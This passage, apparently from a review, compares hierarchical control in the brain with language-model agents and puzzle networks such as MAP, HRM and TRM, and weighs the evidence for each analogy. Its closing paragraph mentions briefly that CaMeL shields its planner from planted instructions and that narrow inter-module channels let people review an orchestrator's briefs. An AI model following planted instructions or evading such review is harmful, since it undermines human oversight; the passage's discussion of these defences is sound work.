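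Chau and colleagues reach a similar judgement in their 2025 review. They find substantial support for an order of abstraction with the frontopolar cortex at the top, but say connectivity data do not seem to support the same order. They suggest that several hierarchies can exist at once, partly because long and short loops connect regions of the cortex. In their own proposal, the frontopolar cortex breaks complicated information into simpler features, and the middle region, which lies behind it, directs how it does so.

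Patients with frontopolar damage often have normal scores on standard tests but struggle with less structured problems. In one study, 18 such patients generally did well on a puzzle about moving discs between rods, but planned a trip poorly when they had to respect limits on time and cost. Another patient, Z.P., could recall an instruction to respond to an occasional signal but often failed to respond when the signal came. These deficits would make sense if the region sat at the top of a hierarchy, since damage there should spare simpler tasks, or if it were specialised in handling several pieces of information at once.

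The patient evidence is not entirely consistent either. Damage that included the frontopolar cortex impaired analogical reasoning in one study, but a larger study of 247 patients linked such impairments to a network further back. Badre and Desrochers add that the frontmost region can be active even when a person follows a simple, concrete rule, if they also have to keep track of a pending task. The evidence better supports a special role for this region in using remote or hypothetical information than a role as the brain's overall controller.

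### Can a flat network produce the same behaviour?

*Everyday robotic action* warns that a task can have a hierarchical description without requiring an action system with separate processing levels. Making coffee, for example, can be described as a hierarchy with a goal at the top, subgoals such as adding sugar below it, and movements such as picking up a spoon at the bottom.

Many older models did build in such levels. They had one unit for making coffee, which activated units for the steps, which activated units for the movements. *We do as we construe* criticises these models because they fix the steps and their order in advance, so adding the milk before the sugar might require a completely different routine.

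In 2004, Botvinick and Plaut offered an alternative, a recurrent neural network that learned to make coffee and tea in simulation. In simplified form, its internal state at step t is

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁),

where xₜ describes what the network sees and holds, hₜ₋₁ is its previous state, W and U are learned weights, and f is a fixed function. The network chooses its next action from hₜ. No unit stands for "make coffee" by design. Information about the current task and step is spread across the same set of units, which carry it forward from one action to the next.

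The network learned both tasks, including steps they share, such as adding sugar. When Botvinick and Plaut slightly disturbed its internal state, it made mistakes like those of distracted people, sometimes switching to the other task after a shared step. Stronger disturbance produced the disorganised behaviour seen in some patients with brain damage. The structure of people's actions and the errors they typically make therefore do not, by themselves, show that the brain has separate levels of control.

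Brain imaging gives this account some support. *ACC representations of reward-driven motivation over hierarchically-organized behavior* compared brain scans of people performing a coffee and tea task with a recurrent network's internal states. The study tested whether steps that produced similar states in the network also produced similar patterns of brain activity. The largest area of agreement was in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. But the cascade and rule-abstraction models mainly concern the outer surface, so both accounts could be right about different regions. A network with built-in levels might also match the brain data.

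In *Distributed Representations for Cognitive Control in Frontal Medial Cortex* (*Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*), Colin, Ikink and Holroyd compared flat and hierarchical recurrent networks. Built-in hierarchy gave no overall performance advantage, though it seemed to help with non-routine behaviour that needs more control. The network that best matched the brain data was trained with a penalty on long connections, and it developed a gradient from concrete to abstract information without separate levels. A front-to-back gradient in the brain could therefore arise from pressure to keep connections short, without one region controlling another.

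Other behavioural evidence favours hierarchy. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* found that people combined actions into sequences and carried them out without waiting for the result of each step. A model that chose between single actions and whole sequences explained their choices better than a flat model of how people learn the value of individual actions. This is evidence against treating every action as a separate choice, but it does not rule out Botvinick and Plaut's alternative, because the flat model was not a recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps.

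### How the basal ganglia select what enters working memory

Any system that holds a goal while acting has to keep some information and replace the rest. A person waiting for a doorbell should remember the friend's request but ignore most of what is on the radio. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, may help to make this selection. O'Reilly, Herd and Pauli, in *Computational models of cognitive control* (2010), review models in which they act as a gate:

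1. The output regions of the basal ganglia normally inhibit the thalamus, a relay to the cortex. The gate is closed, and the prefrontal cortex keeps what it already holds.
2. When something important arrives, cells in the striatum, the input region, inhibit those output regions.
3. This releases the thalamus, which allows part of the prefrontal cortex to take in the new information.
4. Dopamine signals from better or worse results than expected teach the striatum when to open the gate.

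Levy describes separate loops that run from parts of the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. Damage to the part of the striatum connected to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can impair working memory, much as damage to that cortical area does.

The loops also have a front-to-back order. Vogelsang and D'Esposito report that front regions of the lateral prefrontal cortex connect to both the front and back of the striatum, while regions further back connect only to the back. About 20 per cent of the fibres from the lateral frontal cortex reach parts of the striatum that also receive fibres from other regions of that cortex. This arrangement could let an abstract goal influence when more concrete information enters working memory. Vogelsang and D'Esposito also propose, as a hypothesis for future studies to test, that regions with more dopamine receptors have greater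 influence over those with fewer.

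## How closely do agents resemble the brain, and does the resemblance help?

The gate in the basal ganglia has a counterpart in a language-model agent, whose software decides what to put into the context and what to leave out. The two could resemble each other in several ways:

- Function: they do the same job. Both select what to keep for later use.
- Internal organisation: their parts divide the job in the same way. The brain's gate is separate from the cortex that holds the memory, and dopamine signals teach it when to open. An agent would match this if a separate component did the selecting and learned from rewards.
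- Activity: the agent's internal states change in step with recordings from a brain doing the same task.

An agent that resembles the brain in one respect may not resemble it in others. Botvinick and Plaut's network performed a simulated coffee-making task, and made the mistakes people typically make, without the separate levels that older models had. A network's states can also match a brain recording simply because both follow the steps of the same task. Testing whether copying the brain makes an agent better requires comparing that agent with one of a less brain-like design.

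### Modules modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Earlier work found that language models often planned routes between rooms with no connecting door, although they could recognise such routes as impossible when asked about them separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) responded in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* by giving each part of planning to a separate call of the model. The six modules of their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) all use the same language model, but each has its own instructions and up to three examples.

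| Module | What it does | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Divides the goal into subgoals | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes actions | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the state after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
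| Orchestrator | Decides whether the agent has reached a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

MAP's Orchestrator has a narrower job than the orchestrators described so far, since it doesn't delegate work. To choose a move, MAP searches ahead:

1. The Actor proposes B actions for the current subgoal.
2. The Monitor checks them. If one breaks a rule, the Actor gets feedback and tries again.
3. The Predictor works out the state each action would lead to.
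4. The search repeats these steps from each predicted state until it is L moves deep.
5. The Evaluator scores the final states, and MAP takes the first action on the path to the best one.

With B = 2 and L = 2, MAP predicts six states and scores four of them before it moves. If the scores are 5, 3, 4 and 6 steps remaining, it takes the action that leads towards the state with 3.

Mondal and colleagues tested MAP in four domains, mostly with GPT-4. The first was finding routes through connected rooms, including cases where a connection disappeared or a reward's value changed. MAP solved every problem that involved finding the larger of two rewards. When rewards changed, it did no better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples. The second was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. MAP solved nearly seven times as many three-disc problems as GPT-4 with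 a plain prompt.

The third domain was PlanBench, a planning benchmark. On its problems about transporting goods, MAP solved 24 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step. On a block-stacking task in which everything had a misleading name, the figures were 27.4 and 10.6 per cent. The fourth domain was StrategyQA, a set of questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. MAP answered 87.7 per cent correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent for step-by-step reasoning.

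To find out which modules mattered, Mondal and colleagues removed them one at a time on the three-disc puzzle. Removing the Monitor hurt performance most. Without it, 31 per cent of the proposed moves broke the rules, compared with none when they removed a different module. Removing the search or the TaskDecomposer also lowered the success rate.

These results support checking more strongly than hierarchy. The TaskDecomposer wrote only one intermediate subgoal per problem, and Mondal and colleagues switched it off for the route-finding tasks, including the one with the perfect score. On the Tower of Hanoi, it received a known strategy for dividing the problem. Giving the same strategy to GPT-4 alone improved its results, though MAP still did better. MAP also required many more model calls than a single prompt, and Mondal and colleagues list its cost as a limitation.

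The Monitor's success doesn't depend on its likeness to the anterior cingulate cortex either. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether a disc may go on a peg, and would probably help as much. These experiments used only GPT-4 and Llama3-70B. A current reasoning model can check its steps in writing before it answers, so it might gain less from a separate Monitor.

Matching modules to brain regions by function also lets an engineer justify many different designs. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists ten functions for an agent and assigns each to areas of the brain. It assigns the anterior cingulate cortex to emotion, while MAP uses the region as the model for an error checker. Neuroscientists have linked the region to both functions, so neither assignment is wrong.

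### A slow module and a fast one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, copies something more specific: the brain's use of different time scales. It is a small network for solving puzzles, with 27 million parameters, and not a language-model agent. It reads a grid, such as an unfinished Sudoku, and outputs a completed grid without writing any reasoning or using tools. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. With x as the puzzle, the modules update their states as follows:

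- fast state, at every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x);
- slow state, once every T steps: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

An output network then computes the answer from z_H. The process can repeat up to 16 times, each pass starting from the final states of the previous one. In the main experiments T was 2, so the fast module ran only twice as often as the slow one.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. They reported that it scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. That was higher than some much larger language models scored at the time, though the best large models now score far higher.

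The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, investigated the source of HRM's score. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 per cent on hidden tasks, still impressive for such a small network. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, and matched it when each made a single pass. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

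Repeating the whole pass mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from the extra passes during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. The gain came from practice at improving a draft answer, which does not require two levels.

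*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both kinds of update. It still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau describes them without reference to hierarchy. The state y is the current draft answer, and z is the reasoning behind it. The network updates z six times, then y once, and repeats. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

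| Test | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 5–7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55 | 87 |
| Maze-Hard | 75 | 85 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40 | 45 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 | 8 |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that TRM won the competition's first prize for papers. Using separate networks for the two updates doubled TRM's parameters but lowered its accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4 to 82.4 per cent. TRM still updates its two states at different rates, so its success is evidence against separate modules but does not show whether the different rates help.

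Changing the training method had a larger effect. HRM learns only from the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defend this shortcut partly on the grounds that it is more biologically plausible than tracing errors back through every step. When TRM was trained with a similar shortcut, its accuracy on Sudoku fell to 56.5 per cent, close to HRM's, so the more brain-like method was worse in this case.

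Neither network can take on an unfamiliar kind of ARC-AGI puzzle the way a language-model agent can take on a new task. Both receive a code that identifies the puzzle and must have trained on examples of it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM solved nothing when a blank or random code replaced the right one. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle also added 10.75 points to TRM's score.

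### Does HRM work like a brain inside?

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's internal states with recordings from the cortex of mice. In mice, activity in higher areas varies in more independent ways than activity in sensory areas. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If a state varies equally along four directions, PR is 4, and if nearly all its variation is along one, PR is close to 1. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow state had a PR of 90 and its fast state a PR of 30, a ratio of 2.98. In mouse cortex the ratio was about 2.25. Before training, HRM's two states had almost the same PR, so the difference came from learning.

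This is a similarity in one summary statistic, and it has a simpler explanation. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the slow state holds the current draft of the answer. Across 100 different Sudokus, a state that stores the answer will probably vary in many ways, whether or not it directs anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Changing the states gives a better idea of what they do. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) froze each state early in a run. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. On mazes, by contrast, when they inserted the fast state from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onwards, while inserting another maze's slow state had little effect until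 the final output.

Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's "high-level" module held the developing solution in one task but not in the other, so the model did not show the fixed division between planning and detail that the brain analogy suggests. They also found that transformers with a single repeated state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku.

### Language-model layers and the timing of speech

For language, researchers have compared activity in models and brains more directly. In a typical study, people listen to a story while electrodes on the surface of the brain record activity, and a language model processes the same words. The researchers test how well each layer's activations predict the recording at each moment before and after a word. If the later the layer, the later the activity it best predicts, then the order of the layers matches the order of processing in the brain.

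The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) describes research that compared brain recordings with the layers of language models over time. *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (2023) cites earlier work by Schrimpf and colleagues in which models that predicted language better also tended to predict brain activity better.

Such matches concern how people understand speech. Someone listening to a story doesn't have to choose actions, hold a subgoal or decide when to give it up, so the brain recordings contain little of what an upper level of control would do.

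The location of a match can be misleading too. Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe, roughly coincides with areas 44 and 45, to which the cascade model assigns contextual control. A language-model layer that predicts activity there may therefore be matching grammar processing rather than control. To study control, researchers could keep the words the same and change the goal. For example, people could hear the same story twice, listening first for names and then for times, while the model receives the story with the same two instructions. If the model's states changed between the two tasks in the same way as the brain's, the match would be evidence about how they handle goals.

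### Do agents need an artificial prefrontal cortex?

In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models resemble people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who can speak fluently and keep their general knowledge but fail at plans with several steps. They think more training on text won't fix this, and that engineers should instead build a separate executive system around the model to divide goals, manage memory and choose tools. The system should include an artificial anterior cingulate cortex, a small component that monitors for conflicts and errors. They call this change of emphasis the "Prefrontal Turn".

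They acknowledge that their analogy is functional, not anatomical, and supports only the distinction between knowledge and executive control. It doesn't establish that the executive must be a separate component. The patients show that brain damage can impair one and spare the other, but training might develop both together in an artificial network, and the trained flat agents in *HiPER* did come to work on one subgoal at a time. The proposal for an error checker has more support, because MAP performed much worse without its Monitor.

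Tian and colleagues also use the analogy to argue that the executive should run on the user's own device. They estimate that a remote model adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to each action, or 10 to 50 seconds over a task of 50 to 100 actions. Some tasks can't tolerate such delays, but the brain is a poor argument for putting the executive closest to where actions are carried out. Its fastest responses come from the spinal cord and brainstem, while the prefrontal cortex can respond more slowly. The robots whose levels run at different speeds follow the same pattern, with a slow planner above fast controllers.

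### Where an agent's control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts how brains and language-model agents came to combine prediction with control. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and they predict because prediction improves control. Newer circuits adjust older ones without replacing them, so the cortex influences loops in the brainstem and spinal cord that already worked. A language model starts as a predictor of text, and engineers add control afterwards by connecting it to software that runs tools, stores memory, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. The paper names the boundary between the model and this software after Descartes' division between mind and body, but makes no claim about minds.

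In the migration, the orchestrator and the billing subagent are both language models with software around them, so the boundary between model and software is different from the one between an upper and a lower level. A tired person knows they are tired without being told. But if the software stops the subagent after 300 tool calls, the model learns how many calls remain only if the software writes the number into its context. Without that number, it may start on a large file at call 295.

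According to *The Cartesian Cut*, the division makes agents sensitive to small changes in prompts and formats. It can also leave agents poor at predicting what their actions will achieve, because they learned mostly from records of what other people did. But the division has advantages. Human text already contains solutions that would take a lot of trial and error to discover, and developers can log, test and restrict whatever crosses the boundary.

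The paper describes a range of designs, from models that only advise people to integrated agents that learn their own memory and stopping rules, but it doesn't recommend making agents more like brains. Integrated agents might cope better with changing conditions, but they would be harder to inspect and restrict. Reinforcement learning on tool use is already making some agents more integrated. For example, *HiPER* trained a model to decide when to switch subgoals, a decision that a program might otherwise have made.

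This account explains known weaknesses of agents well, but it includes no experiment that moves one function across the boundary while keeping everything else the same. Kobayashi and colleagues came close with their puzzle-sized networks, where learned switching worked but switching at every step did not.

### Brain and agent compared

The table compares a brain with a typical two-level agent.

| | Brain | Language-model agent |
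|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Higher areas hold information for longer, while fast loops keep running below them | Both levels often run at the same speed, but the upper one decides less often |
| Feedback | Signals pass continually between areas in both directions | Tool results reach the lower level at once, and the upper level gets a report later |
| Learning | Many areas adjust their own connections during use | Weights usually stay fixed during use, and training may change one level or both |
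| Channel | Dense connections between areas | Mostly text |

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that time scales lengthen from lower to higher areas of the cortex. In an agent, the difference in time scale between levels depends on how the designer divides the work. The migration's orchestrator makes a new decision perhaps once in 300 tool calls, but only because each package takes that many. If a package had only one file, the orchestrator would decide almost as often as its subagent.

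The difference in feedback is larger. In the theory of predictive coding, which Rao and colleagues favour, each area of the cortex sends a prediction to the area below and receives the error. In simplified form,

e = x − f(r),

where r is the higher area's estimate of the situation, f(r) is the activity it predicts in the lower area, x is the actual activity and e is the error. Suppose someone lifts a carton that they believe is full, and it is empty. The error appears as soon as the arm moves, and it corrects their belief about the carton without anyone having to decide that it is worth reporting. Neurons in several sensory areas do seem to signal predictions or errors, though neuroscientists disagree about how far the theory extends.

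An agent could borrow the principle without copying the brain's anatomy. In the migration, the orchestrator would send its expectations, such as "times stay in local time", along with the subgoal, and the subagent would have to report every mismatch. Like the required fields in Codex, this would catch only mismatches with expectations that someone had written down.

Predictive coding also gives each area its own learning signal. The error that quickly corrects an estimate also changes the connections between neurons more slowly. Agents usually learn from a reward at the end of a task, which leaves the problem of working out which steps contributed to it, known as credit assignment. The brain also broadcasts reward signals such as dopamine to many areas at once, so the contrast isn't absolute. Rao and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions, learning from local errors gives the same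 results as the standard method for training artificial networks.

The channel between an agent's levels is narrow by comparison. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A 500-token report therefore carries at most about a kilobyte, while the subagent's 150,000-token record can carry up to 300 times as much. Figure's robots partly avoid this limit by passing a vector of numbers between networks, but people can't read the vector.

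*The Cartesian Cut* treats the narrow channel as a bottleneck, since anything the model can't put into words or tool calls never reaches the rest of the system. But some of the protection that levels can offer depends on the channel being narrow. CaMeL keeps planted instructions away from its planner by controlling what passes between its parts, and a reviewer can read an orchestrator's brief before a subagent acts on it. Dense two-way connections like those in the cortex would make both the control and the review much harder.
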